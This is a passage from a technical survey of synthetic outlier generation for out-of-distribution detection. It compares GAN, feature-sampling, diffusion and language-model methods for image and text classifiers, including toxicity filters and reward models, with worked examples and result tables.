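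Inpainting and shifts in feature space can fail in the opposite direction, by producing ID examples instead of outliers. Ilyas and colleagues tried to replace 9,952 cars, but in 1,307 cases the result was still a car. With these in the unfamiliar class, AP for cars was 51.0%, and restoring the originals raised it to 54.7%. Checking only that the region contains an object would not have caught any of them, so the check has to test whether the object belongs to a known class.

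A program can check shifted features, which can't be inspected by eye, by comparing them with the features of held-out ID images. If many shifted outliers lie closer to the centre of a known class than a typical member of that class does, the search has shifted them too far, and the developer should reduce $\rho$. A drop in ID accuracy is a later sign of the same problem. DOE's loss of four points on CIFAR-100 may be an example of this.

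## Generating outliers with a model

Sometimes no suitable outlier dataset exists, or none resembles the classifier's training images closely enough. A developer can then generate outliers, either as images or as points in the classifier's feature space. Early methods learned to do this from the in-distribution (ID) data alone, while most newer ones use a large pretrained image generator.

### A generator trained alongside the classifier

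Lee and colleagues trained three networks together: the classifier $f$, a generator $G$ that turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ that estimates the probability that an image comes from the ID data. The joint objective is

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{in}[-\log f_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,f(x'))] + \mathbb{E}_{in}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x'))]$$

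where $x'$ is a generated image. The first two terms are the outlier exposure loss, up to a constant, and the last two are the usual objective of a GAN. Each training step has three parts:

1. Update the discriminator to raise the last two terms.
2. Update the generator to lower the second and fourth terms.
3. Update the classifier to lower the first two terms.

Lee and colleagues' argument that this procedure must converge doesn't hold. They state that the procedure steadily lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update raises it.

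The generator's two terms together favour images at the edge of the ID data. Take three possible images for a ten-class classifier, with $\lambda = 1$ and invented values:

| Generated image | KL | $D$ | KL + log(1 − $D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 3.82 | 0.60 | 2.90 |
| Odd, roughly dog-like shape | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| Noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The odd shape has the lowest loss. The typical dog has a high loss because the classifier is confident about it. The last term does not lower the loss for the noise because the discriminator easily classifies it as generated.

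The generator lowers its loss by producing images on which the classifier is already unsure, which limits how much the classifier can learn from them. An image of a wolf that the classifier confidently labels a dog would have the same high KL divergence as an image of a real dog, so training moves the generator away from the images that would correct the classifier most.

The toy experiment supporting the use of nearby outliers had two Gaussian clouds as classes and used 100 outliers at a time. The distant outliers filled a square from −50 to 50 on each axis, and the nearby ones filled a square from −20 to 20. After training on the nearby outliers, the network's predictions had low confidence everywhere outside the clouds, even in the parts of the larger square that contained no outliers.

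The smaller square has 16% of the larger one's area, so its outliers were about six times as dense. Matching that density in the larger square would take 625 outliers, and Lee and colleagues expect that more outliers there would also have worked. Placing outliers near the data therefore mainly reduces how many are needed. The reduction grows quickly with dimension. With the same side lengths in ten dimensions, matching the density of 100 outliers in the smaller box would take about 950,000 in the larger one.

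At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the method raised the share of LSUN scenes that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected as unfamiliar from 14.0% to 39.1%. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each test set, which a developer facing unknown inputs can't do.

### Gaps in the boundary

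*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) argues that the GAN's images cover only part of the boundary around the ID data. The discriminator is the only part of the joint objective that rewards the generator for variety, because it learns to recognise images that the generator produces too often.

Their alternative uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. The images it can produce form a kind of curved sheet within the space of all possible images. Some outliers should lie just above or below the sheet, and others on the sheet but beyond the region that the training data occupy. For the first kind, the method takes a training image $x$ and moves it a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $v$ perpendicular to the sheet:

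$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$$

For the second kind, it finds the distance from the class average within which 95% of the training codes fall, picks compressed codes at that distance, and decodes them into images.

With handwritten digits as the ID data, Vernekar and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 99.6% on handwritten letters, compared with 93.0% for the GAN method. This doesn't show that better coverage was the reason, because they also replaced the uniform target with a reject class. A reject class has its own advantage because ReLU networks tend to become confident in one answer far from the data, and that answer can be "none of these".

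Covering the boundary is also much harder for photographs. A digit image has 784 pixels and the autoencoder used eight numbers to represent each one, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions. Most changes in those directions altered the background, which is easy to notice because every digit has a plain background.

### Early GANs against real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN outliers with real web photographs on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the GAN-trained network on the photographs (averages over all test sets, OOD inputs positive):

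| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by MSP | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| With GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Then with real outliers | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN slightly improved the overall ranking but not the results at the strict threshold. Real outliers improved both, and by much more. The last row also includes extra training and the earlier GAN outliers, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

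Hendrycks and colleagues used one classifier and the default settings of Lee and colleagues' code for every test set, so their test was stricter than the original. But it is weak evidence about newer generators. The GANs of the time couldn't reliably produce larger images, so Hendrycks and colleagues left out Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The GAN they tested had also learned only from CIFAR photographs, which gave it no basis for generating entirely new kinds of object. A modern diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, can be trained on billions of captioned pictures.

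### Sampling features from a Gaussian: VOS

VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis) generates features instead of images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance for all of them. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Update a store of recent features, with 1,000 examples per class.
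2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance.
3. Draw 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one as an outlier.
4. Train the classifier on the ID data, and train a small additional network to tell ID inputs from outliers by their energy.

Step 4 needs no energy margins. The small network outputs a probability of being ID, which also serves as the detection score.

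An example with one feature shows how the sampling works. Suppose three dogs have the values 2, 3 and 4, and three trucks have 9, 10 and 11. The class means are 3 and 10, and the shared standard deviation is about 0.82. The least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies 3.9 standard deviations, or 3.2, from its class mean. The dog outliers therefore fall near −0.2 or 6.2, and the truck outliers near 6.8 or 13.2. Over many steps, outliers appear on both sides of each class.

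Now suppose that the dogs come in two different breeds, with values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2. Their mean is still 3, but the shared standard deviation rises to 1.7, which puts the dog outliers near −3.6 or 9.6. Those near 9.6 lie among the trucks, and VOS doesn't detect this because it doesn't compare dog outliers with the other classes. VOS also generates no outliers around 3, even though no dog has that value, because the Gaussian's density is highest there.

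Unlikely draws are also less extreme when there are many features. With 128 independent features, the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about a quarter farther from the mean than a typical draw.

On CIFAR-10, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the plain energy score (ID inputs positive), and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The paper lists the GAN method at an FPR95 of 37.30% and an AUROC of 89.60%, the same figures that Hendrycks and colleagues had published. If Du and colleagues copied them, the FPR95 values for VOS and the GAN method can't be compared, because they use opposite conventions for which inputs count as positive.

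They also compared VOS with real outliers, on an object detector for 20 everyday kinds of object. The AUROC on unfamiliar objects was:

| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, energy score | 83.7% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Random noise as features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs, outlier exposure | 90.2% |

VOS came within 1.5 points of training on real photographs, although the two methods also used different losses. Using random noise as outliers, without regard to where the classes lie, produced almost half the gain that VOS did. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from training the additional network.

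### Dropping the Gaussian: NPOS

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) introduced NPOS, which makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It uses the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training features, which is large when the point lies in a sparse region. NPOS picks training examples with large distances, adds random noise to their features and keeps the results farthest from the training data.

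In the example with two breeds and $k = 2$, the distances are 0.4 for the dogs at 0.8 and 1.2, and 0.2 for the dog between them. NPOS therefore starts from one of the outer two, say the dog at 1.2. If random noise produces the candidates 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1, their distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1, so NPOS keeps 2.1. That point lies in the gap between the breeds, which VOS left empty.

The filter can fail. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, warns that some of the outliers can lie within the training data. For example, if all the candidates around a dog land among other dogs, the filter keeps the farthest one even though it is still a dog.

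### Limiting direction and distance: GCOS

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, control both the direction and the distance of each outlier. Their method, GCOS, finds the directions in which the features of a class vary least. It starts at the class mean $\mu$ and moves along such a direction $v$:

$$z = \mu + \alpha v$$

The distance $\alpha$ depends on a separate set of ID examples. GCOS scores how unusual each example is by its Mahalanobis distance, which sums the squared deviation in each direction divided by the variance in that direction. The 95th and 99th percentiles of these scores set the lower and upper limits for the outliers.

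Suppose a class has two features with variances of 4 and 0.04, and an outlier's score must lie between 6 and 9. Along the second feature, an outlier at distance $\alpha$ has a score of $\alpha^2/0.04$, so $\alpha$ must lie between 0.49 and 0.60. Along the first feature, the same scores would require distances between 4.9 and 6.0. GCOS uses only the second feature, so its outliers are close to the class in Euclidean distance but have combinations of feature values that hardly any member has. It places no outliers beyond the ends of the class along the first feature.

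One version averages all the low-variance directions into a single $v$. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, so this average depends on the arbitrary signs the software returns. The version that handles each direction separately avoids this problem.

Karzanov and Detyniecki concentrated on test images close to the ID data. The AUROCs were:

| Outliers | Recoloured digits | New dog breeds | Defective products | Other eye diseases |
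|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

GCOS was the best of the three on every dataset, and it avoided VOS's large loss on defective products. The digits are weak evidence for detecting new classes, because a familiar digit in a new colour is a covariate shift. The dog test may also have only 20 unfamiliar images, since every classifier trained for this comparison has an FPR95 there that is a multiple of 5%. On eye diseases, the most practical case, GCOS's FPR95 was still 73%.

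In all three feature-space methods, the loss on a sampled feature vector can correct only the layers that come after the features, because the vector has no corresponding image. If a wolf and a dog produce the same features, no outlier in feature space can separate them. The loss on the ID data can still change the earlier layers, but that data contains no wolves.

### Decoding unusual embeddings: Dream-OOD

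*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, a method that uses Stable Diffusion to turn sampled features into pictures. Stable Diffusion first converts a text prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning, but an embedding doesn't have to correspond to actual words.

Dream-OOD first trains an image network whose features $z$ point in the same direction as the embedding $w_y$ of the correct class name:

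$$-\log \frac{e^{\,w_y^{\top} z / t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,w_j^{\top} z / t}}$$

With $t = 0.1$ and two classes, products of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "truck" give "dog" a probability of 95%. Once training has aligned pictures and words, Dream-OOD samples unusual features as NPOS does and gives them to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name. Features near the edge of the "jellyfish" class produce an image that resembles a jellyfish but isn't quite one.

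Label mixing is a simpler method that does not require training an image network. It averages the embeddings of two class names and generates an image from the result. Du and colleagues found that this image can easily still show one of the two classes. A picture of a cat beside a dog would also fail as an outlier, since both animals are familiar.

They compared several ways of choosing the embedding, with the same number of images each time (ID inputs positive):

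| Embedding | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name plus random noise | 45.3% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Class name plus learned noise | 48.1% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Average of two class names | 43.4% | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Names of other classes | 49.9% | 85.9% | 87.8% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

ImageNet-100 consists of 100 classes from ImageNet-1K, and the images in the fourth row were generated from the names of the remaining 900. The AUROC on ImageNet-100 was lower than the 89.5% that the energy score reached without outliers, even though these images should have been varied and plainly outside the known classes.

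A likely reason is that every outlier came from Stable Diffusion while every ID image was a real photograph. Like traces of pasting, traces of the generator are an easy cue for the classifier. A similar remedy is to generate some ID images with the same model and keep their usual labels. Du and colleagues generated such images for another purpose and found that they raised ImageNet-100 accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%.

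On CIFAR-100, the classifier may have learned to use signs of shrinking as another cue. Dream-OOD had an FPR95 of 1.1% on iSUN and 24.3% on LSUN but 70.9% on Places365, although all three mainly show scenes. Later papers list that LSUN set as a resized version, and the outliers generated for CIFAR-100 were large images that also had to be shrunk.

### Steering an image model: GOOD

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change in an embedding can leave the picture unchanged or alter it beyond recognition. Their method leaves the embedding alone and uses the classifier to steer the image while the diffusion model is generating it:

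1. Start from random noise and a prompt that names a known class.
2. At each step, let the diffusion model predict the finished image.
3. Run the classifier on the prediction and compute how each pixel affects an OOD score.
4. Change the unfinished image slightly so that the score rises, then continue removing noise.

GOOD uses an image-level score, the energy, and a feature-level score, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID features. Small changes keep the picture close to the named class, while large ones alter its style and content. Gao and colleagues combine 25 settings so that the outliers range from nearly familiar to obviously strange.

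Many of the generated outliers still look like the original class. Generated hens, for example, often have altered combs, feathers or claws. Training on them could help a classifier reject similar birds, but it could also teach it to reject real hens with damaged combs, even though hens are a known class. Gao and colleagues deliberately include changes of style and domain, so a developer who wants the classifier to tolerate such changes should remove those images.

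The table compares the main methods on ImageNet-100, averaged over four test sets (ID inputs positive). NCIS and BOOD are two successors to Dream-OOD, and ReAct is a post-hoc detector that cuts off unusually large activations:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 48.7% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| ReAct, no outliers | 41.2% | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| GAN | 85.4% | 67.0% | 79.5% |
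| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 92.4% | 87.9% |
| NCIS | 33.9% | 93.3% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8% | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7% | 96.3% | 87.2% |

Diffusion methods have improved steadily, but Dream-OOD was only slightly better than ReAct, which requires no generation or retraining. GOOD's outliers account for less of its lead than the last row suggests. With the energy score, GOOD's FPR95 was three points lower than NCIS's, but its AUROC was slightly worse.

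The combined score accounts for the rest. It adds the feature distance and the energy, with a weight of

$$w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{test}\,\|\,q_{ID})}$$

on the distance. Here $q_{test}$ and $q_{ID}$ are the distributions of feature distances in the test set and in held-out ID data, and $a$ is a constant. The detector therefore needs to see a whole collection of test inputs before it can score any of them. In a system where OOD inputs are rare, the two distributions would be almost the same, $w$ would be close to zero and the score would depend almost entirely on the energy. A developer should expect results nearer 30.8% than 17.7%.

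How the methods rank also depends on the test. Karzanov and Detyniecki tuned Dream-OOD and NCIS for their four datasets and got average AUROCs of 85.8% and 92.0%. GCOS averaged 93.5%, and a classifier trained without outliers averaged 84.6%. On new dog breeds, Dream-OOD reached only 79.0%, nine points below the classifier trained without outliers.

### What generation costs

Sampling features takes little compute because no network has to produce an image. In VOS, all classes have the same covariance, so the developer can draw 10,000 deviations once and add the least likely one to each class mean.

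Diffusion models need far more computation. Du and colleagues generated 100,000 images for Dream-OOD, or 1,000 per class. At an assumed two seconds per image, that would take a single graphics card about 56 hours. GOOD used only 23,000 images, but steering requires a backward pass through the diffusion model at each step. If this triples the time per image, generation would take about 38 hours. The developer only has to generate the images once, unless the classes change.

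A smaller generator may be enough for small images. For CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues compared generators that produce images 512 and 128 pixels wide. The smaller one needed about a tenth of the computation and gave a lower average FPR95 (19.5% against 25.7%), although it did worse on textures.

Generated images also need the same check for known classes as inpainted street objects.

### Synthetic outliers against real ones

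The published results don't show that generated outliers now match real ones. The main comparisons for Dream-OOD, GOOD and GCOS include no classifier trained on real outliers. In direct comparisons, the early GAN did much worse than real outliers, and VOS did slightly worse in object detection. Mukhoti and colleagues' generated images beat only narrow sets of real ones.

Results from different papers suggest that a good pool of real images works better than generated outliers. For CIFAR-10, VOS reached an FPR95 of 24.9%, while Fukuda and Aizawa reached 4.3% with clean web photographs, starting from a nearly identical baseline. For CIFAR-100, GOOD's best result was 19.5%. Random photographs from ImageNet-RC gave 9.4% to 19.3% with energy margins, and DOS reached 3.2% by selecting among those photographs. The networks and test sets differed, so these gaps are only rough.

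ImageNet-100 would allow a much better test, because ImageNet already has real photographs of its other 900 classes. Researchers could train one classifier with 23,000 of these photographs as outliers, another with the same number of images that Stable Diffusion generates from the 900 class names, and a third with GOOD's images. All three should use the same loss and the energy score, and none of the outlier classes should appear in the test sets.

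Diffusion methods also use outside data, although their papers often present them as an alternative to it. Stable Diffusion was trained on 5 billion captioned web images, about 60 times as many as 80 Million Tiny Images contains. Its training data probably includes most of the kinds of object in the usual test sets. This gives Dream-OOD and GOOD more information to work with when they are compared with VOS, which samples its outliers from the ID features alone.

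The dependence on web images matters most where suitable datasets are scarce. A model trained mainly on web images can easily produce animals and furniture, but these are also the easiest images to borrow. It may be much less reliable for retinal scans or industrial sensors. Gao and colleagues found that even with ordinary photographs, Stable Diffusion struggled to produce images with features like those of the texture test set. For specialised images, GCOS is a reasonable first attempt because it needs only the ID data and little computation. Even a few dozen real unfamiliar inputs are worth collecting to test it.

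## Text classifiers and outliers written by language models

Text classifiers are also overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but some remedies for images don't work for text. A photograph of a wolf still shows a wolf after small changes to its pixels, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) therefore prefer entirely new texts to altered versions of existing ones. A developer can borrow such texts from another collection or generate them with a language model.

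### Borrowed sentences

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three small text classifiers. One sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups into twenty discussion groups, one sorted questions from TREC into fifty types, and one labelled movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) positive or negative. The outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the classifiers for two epochs with $\lambda = 1$, twice the weight they used for images.

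| Classifier | FPR90 before | FPR90 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

FPR90 is the share of familiar texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 90% of OOD texts. The figures are averages over ten test sets, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and blogs.

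The result on TREC may be almost perfect partly because TREC contains only questions, while Wikipedia sentences and most of the test texts are statements. The classifier could recognise many outliers just because they aren't questions.

The SST result has a different problem because two of its test sets, movie reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp, also express positive or negative opinions. The FPR90 fell from 83.1% to 32.6% on IMDB and from 82.0% to 11.3% on Yelp, but a sentiment classifier should label a movie review from another website rather than reject it. By the definitions used for images, this is a covariate shift. For a developer who wants the classifier to handle reviews from other sources, part of the improvement is a loss.

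The choice of borrowed text mattered little on SST. The average AUROC was 89.3% with WikiText-2 and 90.1% with books from Project Gutenberg. The paper's detailed SST results, including the IMDB and Yelp figures, also average 90.1%, so they probably come from the Gutenberg run.

Format mattered more. WikiText-2 replaces rare words with a placeholder and surrounds headings with equals signs, which make outliers as easy to spot as blur does in images. Hendrycks and colleagues used simple filters to remove low-quality sentences, but they don't list the steps that brought the outliers closer to the ID texts or give figures for the improvement. They give more detail about a model trained on newspaper text one character at a time, for which they converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed all characters that didn't occur in the newspaper text.

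A developer can check for leftover cues by training a simple classifier to separate ID texts from outliers using only length, capital letters and punctuation. If the classifier separates them easily, the outliers need more cleaning.

The same loss works for language models, which can be treated as classifiers with one class for each possible next word or character. Hendrycks and colleagues trained these models to make uniform predictions on WikiText-2 and flagged texts that the models predicted poorly. The FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for a character-level one. Characters may have been less useful because most English texts have similar spelling patterns.

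### Requests outside a dialogue system's scope

A dialogue system usually begins by classifying the user's intent, or what the user wants. A banking assistant may recognise requests for a balance or a transfer, but users will also ask for things it can't do. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier with a reject class for such requests. The classifier used BERT, a pretrained text network, and was trained with two kinds of outlier.

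One kind consisted of about 500,000 borrowed sentences from a question-answering dataset and from Yelp and IMDB reviews. The other consisted of mixtures of the features $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two requests with different intents:

$$h_{out} = \theta\, h_a + (1-\theta)\, h_b$$

The share $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This method labels every mixture as unknown, whereas MixOE adjusts the target to the share of each image. An even mixture of a balance request and a music request is a reasonable outlier, but a mixture with $\theta = 0.98$ is practically a balance request with the wrong label. In one mixture out of ten, a single request makes up more than 95% of the mixture.

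Zhan and colleagues tested the classifier on CLINC150, which has 150 intents and another 1,200 requests that match none of them. They trained on a quarter or three quarters of the intents and treated the others as unknown. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here for the unknown class:

| Outliers | Accuracy, 25% known | F1, 25% known | Accuracy, 75% known | F1, 75% known |
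|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Borrowed sentences | 37.6% | 36.9% | 69.6% | 48.3% |
| Mixtures | 82.0% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Both | 88.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy in the first row is so low because about four fifths of the test requests were unknown and the classifier had no way to label them as such.

Borrowed sentences alone did badly, probably because an unknown request resembles a known request much more than it resembles a film review. The decision rule may also have contributed, because this classifier rejects a request only if the reject class has the highest probability. A classifier trained without outliers reached an F1 of 73.2% when Zhan and colleagues put a threshold on its MSP, so a threshold on the reject probability might have given much better results with borrowed sentences.

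The source of the borrowed sentences hardly mattered. Replacing them with banking or programming questions changed accuracy by less than one point, but the training also included mixtures, which accounted for most of the improvement. Even a few dozen borrowed sentences were useful.

On a set of banking requests, accuracy dropped significantly when a batch contained 5,000 mixtures instead of the usual 400. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall within known intents. The drop could also be due to the imbalance between the mixtures and the real requests with known intents, since each batch had only 100 of the latter.

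### New labels, then new texts: CoNAL

Mixtures can only combine what the known classes already contain. CoNAL, the method of Xu, Ren and Jia, uses language models to generate texts from new classes:

1. Prompt GPT-3 with the known labels and let it continue the list. Do this five times and pool the new labels.
2. Use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels, such as "happiness" if "joy" is a known class.
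3. Pick one of the new labels at random. Give GPT-J, a smaller language model, one example from each known class and prompt it for an example of the new label.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 100,000 texts.
5. Train the classifier on the ID data and the generated texts.

The examples in step 3 keep the generated text close in style to the ID data, which removes many of the format cues that borrowed text has. But the generated text doesn't always match its label. One text for "disappointment" is about flying away and expresses no obvious disappointment. For AGNews, a collection of news items sorted by topic, Xu and colleagues checked 400 generated texts by hand and found that only 41% belonged to a new class and 50.5% to a known one. Skipping the label step reduced the share of texts that belonged to a new class to 26%.

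An outlier set in which half the texts are familiar is a poor match for a uniform target. With three known classes and $\lambda = 1$, the formula for contaminated pools caps the ideal confidence on familiar texts at 0.78. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the uniform target with a contrastive confidence loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{ID},\; x' \sim \mathrm{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\; c(x') - c(x))\big]$$

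Here $c$ is the MSP. The loss compares every generated text in a batch with every ID text and penalises only the pairs in which the generated text has the higher confidence. Suppose the ID texts have confidences of 0.95 and 0.70 and the generated texts 0.80 and 0.40. Of the four pairs, only the generated text at 0.80 and the ID text at 0.70 add to the loss, so the average is 0.10 / 4 = 0.025. Training lowers the 0.80 and raises the 0.70. It leaves the 0.40 alone, whereas outlier exposure with four classes would push it towards 0.25.

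On TREC-10, a version of the question dataset with fewer classes, outlier exposure on the generated texts cut accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3%. TREC-10 had only 2,800 training questions, compared with 100,000 generated texts. With the contrastive loss, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on every dataset.

For the detection tests, Xu and colleagues removed some classes from each dataset before training and used them as OOD data. Emotion consists of tweets, and TACRED of sentences that describe a relation between two people, places or organisations. The table gives the AUROC:

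| Training | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 46.3% |
| Outlier exposure, Wikipedia text | 85.0% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 46.2% |
| Outlier exposure, generated texts | 74.2% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 53.5% |
| CoNAL | 90.8% | 82.6% | 93.4% | 50.9% |
| Contrastive loss, real texts from the removed classes | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 63.1% |
| Outlier exposure, real texts from the removed classes | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 89.0% |

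Wikipedia text improved the AUROC by only 3.5 points on average here. It was much more useful in 2018, when the test texts came from entirely different sources, so generated texts are most useful when the unfamiliar inputs will resemble the familiar ones.

The best loss depended on how clean the outliers were. With generated texts, the contrastive loss was safer, although outlier exposure detected new classes better on AGNews and TACRED. With real texts from the removed classes, outlier exposure did better on all four datasets and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. A developer who can remove the familiar half of the generated texts therefore has reason to try outlier exposure, with its uniform target, again.

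The method doesn't need an especially large model or many texts. Generating 1,000 texts was enough to improve on ordinary training on all four datasets, measured by a score that combines accuracy and detection. Even a generator with 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of GPT-J, was useful.

### A prompt for each kind of shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with separate prompts for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

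A language model generates near-OOD data from a single prompt, which contains ID examples and a description of the new kind of text. For instance, the prompt may list several public comments and tell the model to write movie reviews with the same sentiment. ID examples would be a poor guide for far-OOD data, so the model generates it in two stages. It first writes ten varied maths questions without answers. A second prompt then gives it five such questions as examples, and it writes new questions with worked solutions. Finally, a filter removes invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts.

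The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to classify text as acceptable, harmful or unfamiliar. They trained one version to detect toxic comments using Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news websites, and the other to detect harmful chatbot answers about unethical behaviour using the BeaverTails dataset.

The table gives the FPR95, with ID inputs as the positive class. The post-hoc column shows the best result from four scores on a classifier trained without outliers: the MSP, the energy, ReAct and DICE, which leaves out the less important weights.

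| ID data | OOD data | Best post-hoc | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (MBPP) | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Movie reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
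| BeaverTails | Programming problems (MBPP) | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | Answers about sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Generated outliers worked as well as real ones when the topic was completely different, but clearly worse when it was similar. When the out-of-distribution answers were about sex, drugs and weapons, generated outliers lowered accuracy on BeaverTails from 83.5% to 68.9%. Real outliers lowered it to 73.5%, so topic similarity accounts for much of the loss.

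The comparison with post-hoc scores shows that outliers help, but not that they have to be generated. Abbas and colleagues did not train a classifier on borrowed text such as WikiText-2. Borrowed text takes less work to obtain, and a classifier trained on it might also separate reader comments from maths problems.

A smaller generator with 8 billion parameters was slightly worse, at 13.6% on movie reviews and 18.8% on ToxiGen. Fine-tuning a copy of the classifier as a separate detector gave similar results to the third output (8.1% and 14.5%). The original classifier still made the predictions, so its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, which makes this the safer design for a system already in use.

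### What a safety filter should do with unfamiliar text

A maths problem isn't toxic, so "not toxic" is the correct label for it in a toxicity filter. Abbas and colleagues still want to detect maths and programming problems, so that these inputs can skip irrelevant filters that take a lot of compute.

The same rule would be dangerous for ToxiGen, which contains toxic statements written without slurs or swear words, because any of these statements labelled unfamiliar would bypass the filter too. A system that detects both kinds of text should let maths problems skip the filter and send unfamiliar social comments to a stricter filter or a person. To do this, it needs more than one output for unfamiliar text.

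ToxiGen also has the same classes as Civil Comments, toxic and non-toxic, so the classifier can label a ToxiGen statement correctly even when it fails to recognise it as unfamiliar. It did this for 111 of the 145 statements it failed to recognise, so counting all 145 as errors understates how useful it was. The other 34 include 25 toxic statements that it labelled acceptable, and these errors matter most for a safety filter.

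### Reward models and selective classification

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. On the RewardBench leaderboard, Starling-RM-7B-alpha picks the better answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning comparisons, so training on its reasoning scores could favour worse answers.

Abbas and colleagues froze this model and trained one extra layer to separate chat from reasoning, so that a developer can discard the unreliable scores. The layer was 94.8% accurate with generated reasoning examples and 95.2% with real ones. It is closer to a topic classifier than a general novelty detector, because it learned to recognise a known weakness. The experiment doesn't test whether it would catch a subject that nobody had identified as a problem, such as legal advice.

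In selective classification, the system discards the inputs it trusts least and answers the rest. The risk is the error rate on the inputs that remain, and the table gives its average over all possible shares of discarded inputs (lower is better):

| ID and OOD data | MSP | DICE | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, ToxiGen | 0.170 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Civil Comments, movie reviews | 0.133 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
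| BeaverTails, sex, drugs and weapons | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| BeaverTails, discrimination and hate speech | 0.143 | 0.178 | 0.155 |

The MSP did better on both BeaverTails pairs even though it removed fewer OOD texts. In the first pair, discarding a fifth of the inputs removed 27% of the OOD texts with the MSP and 44% with generated outliers. The MSP also removed familiar texts with low confidence, which is part of the purpose of selective classification because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. Abbas and colleagues describe these removals as mistakes.

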